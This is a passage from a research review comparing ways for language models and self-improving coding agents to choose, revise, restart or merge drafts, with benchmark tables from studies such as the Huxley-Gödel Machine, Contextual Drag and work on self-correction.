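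To choose a parent, the system uses Thompson sampling. It draws a number for each agent from:

Beta(τ × (1 + tests passed by the clade), τ × (1 + tests failed by the clade))

The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and reaches 2 when half the budget is spent. As τ rises, the distributions narrow and the system explores less. With the figures above, X would beat Y in about 6% of draws at the start, but in fewer than 2% at the halfway point.

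### Testing one task at a time

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every new agent immediately takes a batch of at least ten tests, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates creating agents from testing them. At each step it does one of two things:

- It creates a new agent if N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests already run. After 100 tests, for example, this allows about 16 agents.
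- Otherwise, it gives one existing agent one more task. It picks the agent by Thompson sampling, this time using only the agent's own results.

The system can therefore stop testing a poor agent after a few failures. It can also run many steps at once on different processors, without waiting for a whole batch to finish.

Wang and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies its best version so far. All three started from the same agent, and each could run up to 800 tests. One experiment used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software repair benchmark, and the other used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

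| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The time saving is large, but some of it comes from running steps in parallel rather than from choosing better parents. The differences in score are small. On 60 tasks, a score of 56.7% means two more tasks solved than a score of 53.3%.

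In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite. With GPT-5 mini as the underlying model, it solved 40.1% of the tasks that were not also in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people.

### The correlations behind the claim

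The main evidence about promise comes from a separate analysis, in which Wang and colleagues measured each agent's productivity by its best-scoring descendant at the end of a run. They then checked how well this measure correlated with the metric each system used to choose parents. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that metric was the agent's own benchmark score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the clade's success rate. They excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant from that rate, because otherwise it would have included part of the result it was being checked against.

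| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: clade's success rate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. By either method, an agent's own score was a weak predictor, and the results of its other descendants were a better one.

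It is hard to say how much better, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many agents the correlations are based on. Their rule for creating agents implies about 55 in a run of 800 tests, and the analysis could use only those with at least two tested branches. Even with 55 independent agents, a correlation of 0.51 would be compatible with true values from about 0.29 to 0.68. That range includes SICA's 0.44, so the unweighted SWE-bench result shows no clear advantage. The uncertainty is larger still because agents in the same family tree are not independent.

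The clade estimate also uses more information than an agent's own score. It includes the results of modifications that have already happened, while the score is available before anyone modifies the agent. The finding supports the claim that trials are informative, but it doesn't show whether a careful reading of the agent's code would have predicted the same thing without them.

Luck can also distort the measure of success. An agent that has taken only a few tests can score very high by chance, and an agent with many descendants is more likely to have one that does. Wang and colleagues observed that many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse, partly because easy tasks finish sooner when many tests run at once.

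### What the theorem assumes

The paper also contains a theorem about the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. According to the theorem, a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel Machine. It relies on four assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
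- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

The proof also uses a simplified search in which the system chooses only between continuing from the current parent and continuing from its newest child. In that setting, clade metaproductivity is by definition the value of each choice, so picking the higher one is optimal. The theorem applies to the true clade metaproductivity and gives no guarantee about the estimate that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses, which could be far off after only a few tests.

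### The price of finding out

Trial revisions take much more time and money for agents than for single programs. Zhang and colleagues' main run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) put the cost of this kind of search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000. In their own experiments, creating a new agent cost about $0.12, and testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6.

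The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves money by running fewer tests, but this makes its scores noisier. It divides 800 tests among about 55 agents, so each agent takes fewer than 15 on average. An agent that can solve half its tasks would then typically score about 13 percentage points too high or too low. Combining the results of a clade reduces this noise, but only once the clade has several tested members. Fu and colleagues add that the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives agents different, randomly chosen tasks, so one agent can look better than another just because it got easier ones.

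Early in a search, when the information would be most valuable, the system has few descendants to learn from. An agent without children is the only member of its clade, so its estimated clade metaproductivity is its own benchmark score, the signal that Wang and colleagues found unreliable.

### Drafts with no record

Darzi, Balija and He (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's formula gives every new, untested agent the same distribution, whatever its code contains. With τ at 1, this is Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 50%. On a benchmark where most agents pass a quarter of the tasks, the formula therefore rates an untested agent above most tested ones.

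Darzi and colleagues tried to fill this gap by scoring proposed modifications before running them. For each run, they first tested 96 modified agents. They converted the text of each modification into eight numbers and fitted a simple formula that predicted the new agent's success from those numbers and its parent's score. At each later step, the system proposed eight modifications and created only the agent with the highest predicted success.

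They compared this with a simplified version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tested each new agent on a full set of tasks instead of one task at a time. Both methods used the same total number of tests. The figures are averages over 12 runs, on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Scoring changes first |
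|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Scoring the changes first did slightly better every time. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to +4.7 points, so the gain there could be due to chance. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34.

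The forecasts also required trials, and testing the 96 training examples used 66% to 72% of each run's budget. The method then created only 24 more agents, compared with 144 or 176 for its rival, and still did at least as well. A developer who could reuse the same forecasts in later runs would save much more, but Darzi and colleagues fitted a new formula each time.

### Reading the test output

Work on ordinary programs gives stronger evidence that a draft's promise is partly visible before revision. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTriage, a small language model that helps a larger one repair code. The larger model runs a faulty program, explains the failure and describes several possible edits without carrying them out. CodeTriage reads the test output, the explanation and each proposed edit, then predicts how many revisions it will take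 to reach a working program if that edit is made. The system tries the edit with the best forecast, giving more weight to fixes expected to take fewer revisions.

Sharony and colleagues tested CodeTriage on 5,001 faulty programs, each of which had a known route to a fix. It needed 11.5 revisions on average. AB-MCTS, a search method that learns from the results of earlier revisions, needed 14.6, and choosing at random needed 16.5. CodeTriage's advantage depended on reading the explanation, test output and proposed edit. In a separate set of trials, a version that could not read any of these needed 17.1 revisions, compared with 11.8 for the full model.

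These results count against the strong form of the third view. Learning from trial results took 12% fewer revisions than random search, and reading the evidence first took 30% fewer. But the advantage shrank when CodeTriage worked with 11 repair models that were not used in its training. With a limit of 16 revisions, it solved 84.8% of the problems, while REx solved 83.8% with no training.

CodeTriage also depends on trials. It was trained on a large collection of repair attempts in which every proposed edit had been tried up to a fixed depth, and during a search it uses fresh test output from each new revision. It also uses a description of the edit, and removing only that description raised the average number of revisions from 11.8 to 14.4. So part of a draft's apparent promise comes from the particular plan for changing it.

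### Successors to the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, adds a cheaper signal to test results. When it creates a new agent, a language model compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents from the archive, at about four cents per comparison. SIFT fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the wins and losses, giving each agent a strength s, so that agent i beats agent j with probability s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)). It then favours parents that rank highly on both strength and test accuracy, and is less likely to select agents it has already modified often. An agent can become a parent before its tests have finished.

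With the same Qwen coding model that Wang and colleagues used, SIFT reached 31.1% on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours, compared with 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the coding model and GPT-5.4 as the judge, SIFT scored 35.1%, while a run without a judge scored 29.8%. Three more runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, which suggests that the improvement from the judge was not just luck.

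In one search, the judge gave its top ranking to an agent with lower test accuracy than several others. SIFT modified that agent, and the child became the best of the run, at 42% on the tasks used during the search. Wang and colleagues had this kind of case in mind, but here the judge picked out the parent from its code, before its descendants had produced any results. This is a single example, chosen after the fact. Across 50 agents, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with current accuracy, so it may mostly reflect how good the agents already are. Fu and colleagues do not report how well the ranking correlates with the success of the agents' descendants.

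Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents but expanded the information an agent can use to rewrite its code. In the original system, an agent first looks at one failed task. In the new one, it can also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. These comparisons use records the system already has, so they need no extra tests.

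Both systems ran 200 tests and created 24 agents, using the same Qwen model and the same starting agent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 78.3% with the new system, a difference of three tasks between the two systems. On a Polyglot subset of similar size, it rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and 93.2%, respectively. Liu and colleagues also tested the agents evolved on Polyglot on SWE-bench Pro, a harder repair benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel agent scored 13.3%, slightly below the starting agent's 16.7%, while the new system's agent scored 26.7%. Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

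The Polyglot result counts against treating promise as a fixed property of an agent. Both systems chose parents by the same rule, but better evidence for each rewrite produced much larger gains. How well an agent's descendants perform depends on the method of revision as well as the agent, so a developer who improves that method can no longer rely on results from the old one to choose the next parent.

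## The view that models should not pick one draft to revise

In all three views so far, a system picks a draft and revises it. A fourth group of researchers thinks there are often better uses for the computation. A system can write a fresh draft without looking at the old ones, or show the model several drafts at once and ask for one answer that draws on them all. Neither option requires predicting which draft will improve most.

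The Wikipedia experiment gave one reason to consider this, since fresh answers corrected more of the drafts' mistakes than revisions did.

### Why revisions repeat a draft's mistakes

If a model misreads a certain question in 60% of its attempts, a fresh attempt has a 40% chance of reading it correctly, even when the model misread it in the draft. A revision starts from that draft, and if the model repeats the misreading 90% of the time, the revision has only a 10% chance of correcting it. Revisions therefore tend to fail on the same questions as their drafts, while fresh attempts fail on a different mix.

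Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this effect in 11 models on mathematics, science, coding and puzzle questions. They chose questions that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The models answered each question with no draft, then again after reading one or two wrong solutions, with an instruction to check those solutions first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the results included:

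| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost the least accuracy when given a wrong draft. Warning the open models that the draft was wrong usually did not restore the accuracy they had lost. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, a program can compare the structure of two answers. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than fresh answers were, so the models were reusing parts of its reasoning.

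This test gave models only wrong drafts. In practice many drafts are right, and a right draft usually helps, so Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own drafts, right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of voting among independent answers steadily rose.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared fresh attempts with revisions on 378 short Python problems. After a failure, a small Qwen coding model had up to eight retries. It received either the original problem alone or the problem and its failed program. The failed program came with only a notice that it was wrong, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to explain the fault first.

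| Problems solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an explanation first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Fresh attempts also used the fewest tokens at every size. Adding the test output to the bare notice made no measurable difference, probably because the models changed their programs so little. When they saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

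The disadvantage was smaller for models with better first drafts. A DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the problems on its first try lost 13.8 points when it saw its failed program, while the largest Qwen model, which solved 71%, lost 1.9. This fits the smaller losses that Cheng and colleagues found in stronger models, and suggests that the problem is milder for the best current ones.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) also found no value in showing small models their failing code again. But it found that counterexamples from running the program did help, so the two studies disagree about whether test results are useful.

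### Dividing a budget between drafts and repairs

In an early study, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) examined whether to use a fixed number of attempts for repairs or for fresh drafts. They had GPT-4 and two weaker models write programs, run them against tests, explain any failure and write repairs. They then compared each combination of drafts and repairs with the same total number of fresh drafts.

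With GPT-4 on 300 programming problems, ten drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh drafts. Two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh drafts. Generating more drafts was nearly always worthwhile, but repairing the same draft more times often was not. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

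They also found it hard to predict when repair would be the better choice. Repairs succeeded more often on easy problems, but so did fresh attempts. A high repair rate is therefore not enough to justify revision, since a new draft might have done just as well.

Poor diagnosis of errors limited GPT-4's ability to repair code. When it used its own explanations of 40 failing programs, 33.3% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when it used explanations from human programmers. On the hardest problems, the human explanations raised the share from 3.7% to 14.7%. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were clearly inaccurate, compared with seven of the programmers' 80. These models are long out of date, but comparing a repair method with an equal number of fresh drafts is still the right way to test it.

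### A placebo test of targeted repair

A successful repair may owe nothing to the diagnosis. Any small edit might have worked, or any second attempt. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, separated these explanations by giving each failed program three treatments, with 16 attempts at each:

- The model wrote a new program from the original problem, without seeing the failed one.
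- The software deleted the most suspicious lines, and the model filled the gap.
- As a placebo, the software deleted the same number of lines elsewhere in the program, and the model filled that gap.

A line is suspicious if failing tests run it more than passing tests do. If f failing tests and p passing tests run a line, and F tests fail in total, its score is:

f / √(F × (f + p))

If two tests fail, a line that runs in both of them and in no passing test scores 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1. A line that also runs in two passing tests scores 2 / √(2 × 4), or about 0.71.

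Jha started with 488 failed programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Using only the visible tests, which a user would have, Jha could locate a fault in just 44 programs (9.0%). Another 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. To get a larger sample, Jha used hidden tests to locate the faults, which raised the number of usable programs to 177.

| Treatment | Successful attempts | Programs fixed within 16 attempts | Attempts that reproduced the failed program |
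|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 10.1% | 27.8% | 10.2% |
| Edit to suspicious lines | 4.4% | 6.8% | 48.9% |
| Edit to other lines | 1.1% | 1.1% | 41.4% |

Starting again solved 40 problems that the targeted edits did not, while the targeted edits solved only three that starting again did not. Targeted edits did better than the placebo overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

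Nearly half the targeted edits restored exactly the code that the software had removed, because the surrounding lines strongly suggested it. Widening the typical gap from one line to five nearly eliminated these exact copies, but starting from scratch still worked better.

A targeted edit used about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a new program. Sixteen edits used almost as many tokens as one new program but fixed only 6.8% of problems, compared with 10.1% for the new program. Edits were better only when the budget was too small for a complete program.

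Starting again clearly did better than targeted edits with both Qwen models, but targeted edits did slightly better with Gemma. A Mistral model that Jha added later succeeded in 11.9% of fresh attempts and 0.6% of targeted edits. On the 44 programs whose faults the visible tests could locate, starting again still did better, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

The experiment is a harsh test of repair because the test results determined where the gap was, but the model had to fill it using only the surrounding code. A reviser that can read the error message and change several parts of a program has a better chance of fixing it. The study shows that finding suspicious lines is not enough, but revision based on a good explanation of the error might still work.

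### Letting the model decide when to start again

*SELF-REDRAFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide whether to revise its program or start again. In each round, the model criticises its program without running it and recommends one of three actions. "Pass" returns the program, "refine" makes small improvements, and "redraft" calls for a new approach. The ordinary Self-Refine loop in the experiment offered only "pass" and "refine".

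Chen and colleagues tested six models on 1,055 programming problems, with up to 16 rounds each. The option to redraft raised accuracy by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, or about six problems. It repaired more wrong programs but also broke more right ones, as these three models show:

| Model | Recovery rate, Self-Refine | Recovery rate, Self-Redraft | Harm rate, Self-Refine | Harm rate, Self-Redraft |
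|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.3% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 26.5% | 29.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

With the extra option, Llama repaired another 2.6% of wrong programs and broke another 2.1% of right ones. By the identity given earlier, the option improves accuracy only if fewer than about 55% of the first drafts are right.

To find out whether redrafts changed the approach, Chen and colleagues showed three other models the programs from before and after each change and asked whether the feedback had recommended refining or redrafting. The models were right 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they recognised only 22% to 55% of the redrafts. Many of the supposedly new programs probably kept much of the old method.

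The prompt may partly explain this result. When a model redrafted a program, it saw all its earlier programs and the criticisms of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would have done if they had redrafted without seeing their failed attempts.

### Giving the model every draft

In merging, the model reads several drafts and writes a new answer. One draft may set up a problem correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake, while another gets the arithmetic right. The new answer can combine the correct parts of both, whereas a vote can only choose between their final answers.

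Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, merge mathematics solutions in three steps:

1. The model writes four solutions independently.
2. The software discards the model's long reasoning and keeps the short solution that follows it. These solutions average 570 to 960 tokens, while the full output for a hard problem averages more than 13,000.
3. The model reads the problem and all four short solutions, with a warning that any of them may be wrong, and writes a new solution.

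On AIME 2024 problems where only one of the four drafts was right, merging the drafts gave the right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for majority voting. Voting rarely works in this situation because it has to pick at random if all four answers differ, and it picks a wrong answer if two wrong answers match.

Merging did more here than give the model another attempt. If every success rate were equally likely beforehand, a model with one right answer in four attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of getting a fifth right. The model must have been able to recognise or use the correct draft in many cases.

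When all four drafts were wrong, merging still gave the right answer 5.9% of the time, which voting cannot do. This doesn't show that the model built a right answer out of wrong ones, because a fresh fifth attempt would also be right occasionally, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that its merging method could not produce a right answer from wrong drafts, and that merging works less well when the drafts are too similar.

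Merging also required training before it beat voting for one small Qwen model. Before training, the model averaged 39.4% on five mathematics benchmarks whether it merged four drafts or voted among them. Wang and colleagues trained it on 184,000 examples of a stronger model merging its drafts and another 184,000 direct solutions. Merging then averaged 73.6%, against 70.5% for a vote of four and 71.1% for a vote of five. Most of the improvement came from better drafts, since accuracy on a single attempt rose from 35.9% to 64.3%.

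Larger models benefited more from merging without training, especially those with at least 14 billion parameters. A system can also merge the merged answers again. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated merging beat both repeated revision of one solution and methods that only write solutions in parallel.

Merging drafts does not remove the risk that wrong ones will mislead the model. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally helped, but models could still struggle when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones.

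### Turning criticism into new candidates

The method in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, described earlier, repairs the best two drafts and writes one new solution from scratch. Tomihari and Ichikawa point out that systems usually discard a judge's criticisms after using them to rank the drafts, whereas their system feeds those criticisms back to the model.

The model judges whether a draft meets, violates or is unclear on each requirement of the task. A summary of these judgments guides both the repairs and the new solution. The prompt presents the criticisms as possibilities to check, since they may be wrong. The system then removes duplicates and programs that fail visible tests, and makes its final choice from the rest.

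The method helped most clearly on programming problems where all five original drafts were wrong. It solved 18 of 117 such problems (15.4%) with the Gemma model and seven of 215 (3.3%) with a Qwen model. But Gemma also returned a wrong answer on 18 problems for which at least one original draft was right, so its final accuracy of 88.9% was the same as if it had picked a correct original draft whenever there was one.

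Across all benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below to 4.0 points above that of a system that only ranks the drafts. The largest gain, on a set of 198 science questions, amounts to eight more correct answers. Tomihari and Ichikawa ran each test once and do not claim statistical significance.

It is also unclear how much the criticisms contributed. The main comparison is with selection from the original drafts, not with three more drafts written from scratch. The new candidates also had a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096, which may have helped on problems that needed a long solution.

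The method took less time than the ranking system it was compared with, but it was still slow. On the programming problems, Gemma needed about 40 seconds to write the original drafts and another 109 seconds to check, repair and choose among them. Gemma could have written many more drafts in those 109 seconds.

### Long tasks are harder to restart or merge

Most of this evidence comes from short programs and mathematics problems, where a fresh attempt throws away little useful work. An agent that searches the web or edits a large software project may take hundreds of steps, and starting again can mean repeating all of them. The full records of several attempts also may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

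*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studied merging on search and research tasks, where a model made eight attempts at each task and then tried to combine them. In the paper's own method, AggAgent, the model reads the final answers first, then searches the records of the attempts and opens only the parts it selects to check. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks for a GLM model, and each method's cost beyond that of the eight attempts.

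| Method | Score | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.0% | – |
| Attempt with the highest stated confidence | 39.0% | None |
| Merge summaries of all eight attempts | 41.2% | 41% |
| Merge the final answers | 42.6% | 3.7% |
| Search the records and merge (AggAgent) | 47.9% | 5.7% |

Merging can therefore work on long tasks without special training or loading every record in full. Summaries took a lot of compute and left out important details, especially for long reports. But even the best method in the table first needs eight complete attempts. Lee and colleagues also tested search and research tasks rather than software projects, where parts of two different solutions may not work together.

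In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) present evidence against starting again. They collected 536 failed attempts at web tasks by multi-agent systems. Restarting each task up to three times fixed 6.9% of the failures. Their alternative looks for a suspicious step, such as repeated actions with no progress, restores the record up to that point and continues with an instruction to correct the problem. One such correction per failure fixed 20.2%. Restoring the record at a random step without diagnosis fixed only 3.7%, so keeping earlier work was not enough by itself.

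Fresh attempts also often failed where an earlier attempt had succeeded. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful attempts three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

The experiment used one DeepSeek model at temperature zero, which gives fresh attempts less variety than a higher setting would. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preserving earlier work. In a separate replay test on the same failures, 71% of cases had only two or three steps to restore before the fault. Still, contrary to Jha's result, a targeted correction beat a fresh attempt when the task was long and the model was told what had gone wrong.

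### When a system still has to choose

Fresh attempts produce more candidates, but the user still needs a way to identify a correct one. Verma counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's full tests, and Jha's 16-attempt figures use the same rule. A user without those tests could have a correct program and not know which one it was. Visible tests don't always identify it, since 212 failed programs in Jha's sample passed all of them.

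A system that merges all its drafts into a single answer avoids this final selection. But if it is answering many people's questions and can do extra work on only a few, it still has to choose which ones. If it gives those questions fresh attempts instead of revisions, it needs to predict how much another attempt would add, rather than how much a revision would.

Choosing a draft to revise is hardest to avoid when a fresh start would lose too much and the drafts are too large or too different to merge. An agent may also have to continue from the current state because it has taken actions it cannot repeat, such as sending a message or changing a customer's records.

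Self-improving agents face this problem in every round. Returning to the original agent would discard all the improvements made since, and combining dozens of versions of its code could introduce new faults. They can keep a fresh start as an option, as REx does with programs, but to build on earlier progress they still have to choose which existing version to revise.

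## Whether models can find the faults in their own drafts

A model has to identify which of its drafts are wrong to revise only those. Predicting how much a draft will improve usually also requires identifying the kind of fault, because a slip in the last line is easier to fix than a misread question. A model that can't distinguish these faults has to rely on trial revisions or new drafts instead. Retrieved passages can help a gate, the component that decides whether to revise, predict improvement without finding any fault, but they help little in choosing among several drafts of the same answer.

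Finding and fixing a fault takes three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the fault, and correcting it. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others. The program in the opening example should add the numbers from 1 to 4, but it returns 6. A model may notice that 6 is too low without knowing why. It may then locate the fault in the line that ends the loop one number early. It still has to correct that line without breaking another.

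### The dispute over unaided correction

Early work such as Self-Refine suggested that models could improve many kinds of draft by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite for reasoning when models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
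|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The GPT-4 tests had only 200 questions each, so a four-point drop means eight fewer correct answers. GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is far too large to be due to chance.

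Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% in mathematics and 89.7% on the common-sense questions, since revision could no longer change a right answer to a wrong one. The common-sense result is weak evidence that the model can find faults. Each question had five options, so guessing among the options not yet rejected would find half of the missed answers in two more tries and reach about 88%.

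Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens over many rounds. If each round repairs a share f of wrong answers and breaks a share d of right ones, then:

accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − f − d)ᵗ × (L − starting accuracy), where L = f / (f + d)

If a model corrects a fraction f of its wrong answers in each round of revision and spoils a fraction d of its right ones, its accuracy moves towards a limit, L, wherever it starts. With f at 10% and d at 5%, L is 67%, so a model that starts at 80% gets worse. If f stays at 10% but d is zero, L is 100%, and a model that starts at 50% reaches about 83% after ten rounds. A model that always recognised its right answers could therefore improve a lot even if it corrected few of its wrong ones in each round. This calculation matched the results of five rounds with eight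 models, all now old. It is probably too optimistic over longer runs, because the wrong answers that remain are likely to be the hardest to correct.

Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from better instructions. On a writing task from the Self-Refine study, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the revision prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

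Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that Huang and colleagues' prompts had pushed the models into changing their answers. One prompt told the model to find problems with its answer. In one example, a model correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems, it adds that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest".

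Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction to find problems with more neutral wording and set the temperature to zero. Revision then raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points in each of four models. With the original instruction, accuracy fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 11.7 points for a small Llama model. Higher temperatures made GPT-3.5's revisions worse but hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's.

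The wording therefore caused much of the loss of accuracy, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence that models can find their own faults. Huang and colleagues had also set the temperature to zero and told the model that the answer might be right or wrong, and accuracy still fell. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo. On school mathematics, its accuracy fell by 1.5 points after two reviews in one study and rose by 0.5 in the other, and both changes are small enough to be chance.

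### Locating a fault and correcting it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, while sorting four words alphabetically, PaLM 2 leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step.

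Five models then had to name the step with the first mistake or say that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. People without special expertise marked most of the solutions and almost always agreed with one another, so the mistakes were not obscure.

Checking every step separately helped the models find more mistakes, but it also produced more false alarms, so a model that flags more steps is not necessarily a better critic. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

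The model was much better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. When Tyen and colleagues gave it the location of the mistake and had it continue from there, accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that were already right. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4 repaired more programs when people explained the faults. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to locate mistakes, using examples from other tasks, and it did better than a prompted large model.

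These models are from 2023, and most were checking PaLM 2's work instead of their own. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models struggled to find mistakes in students' solutions even when given a correct solution.

### Models trained to check themselves

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to make models better at checking their work. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero as evidence that such training can bring out self-checking even when the model isn't first taught it from examples.

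To measure the ability, Silver and colleagues let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, and the first model continued from the altered text. They repeated the test with openings that a different model had written. These are the results on school mathematics:

| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
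|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, recovered from nearly all the errors. The ordinary Llama and Qwen models recovered from fewer than half, which is still more than the earlier studies would suggest. Silver and colleagues warn that inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, because the model would have been unlikely to write them itself.

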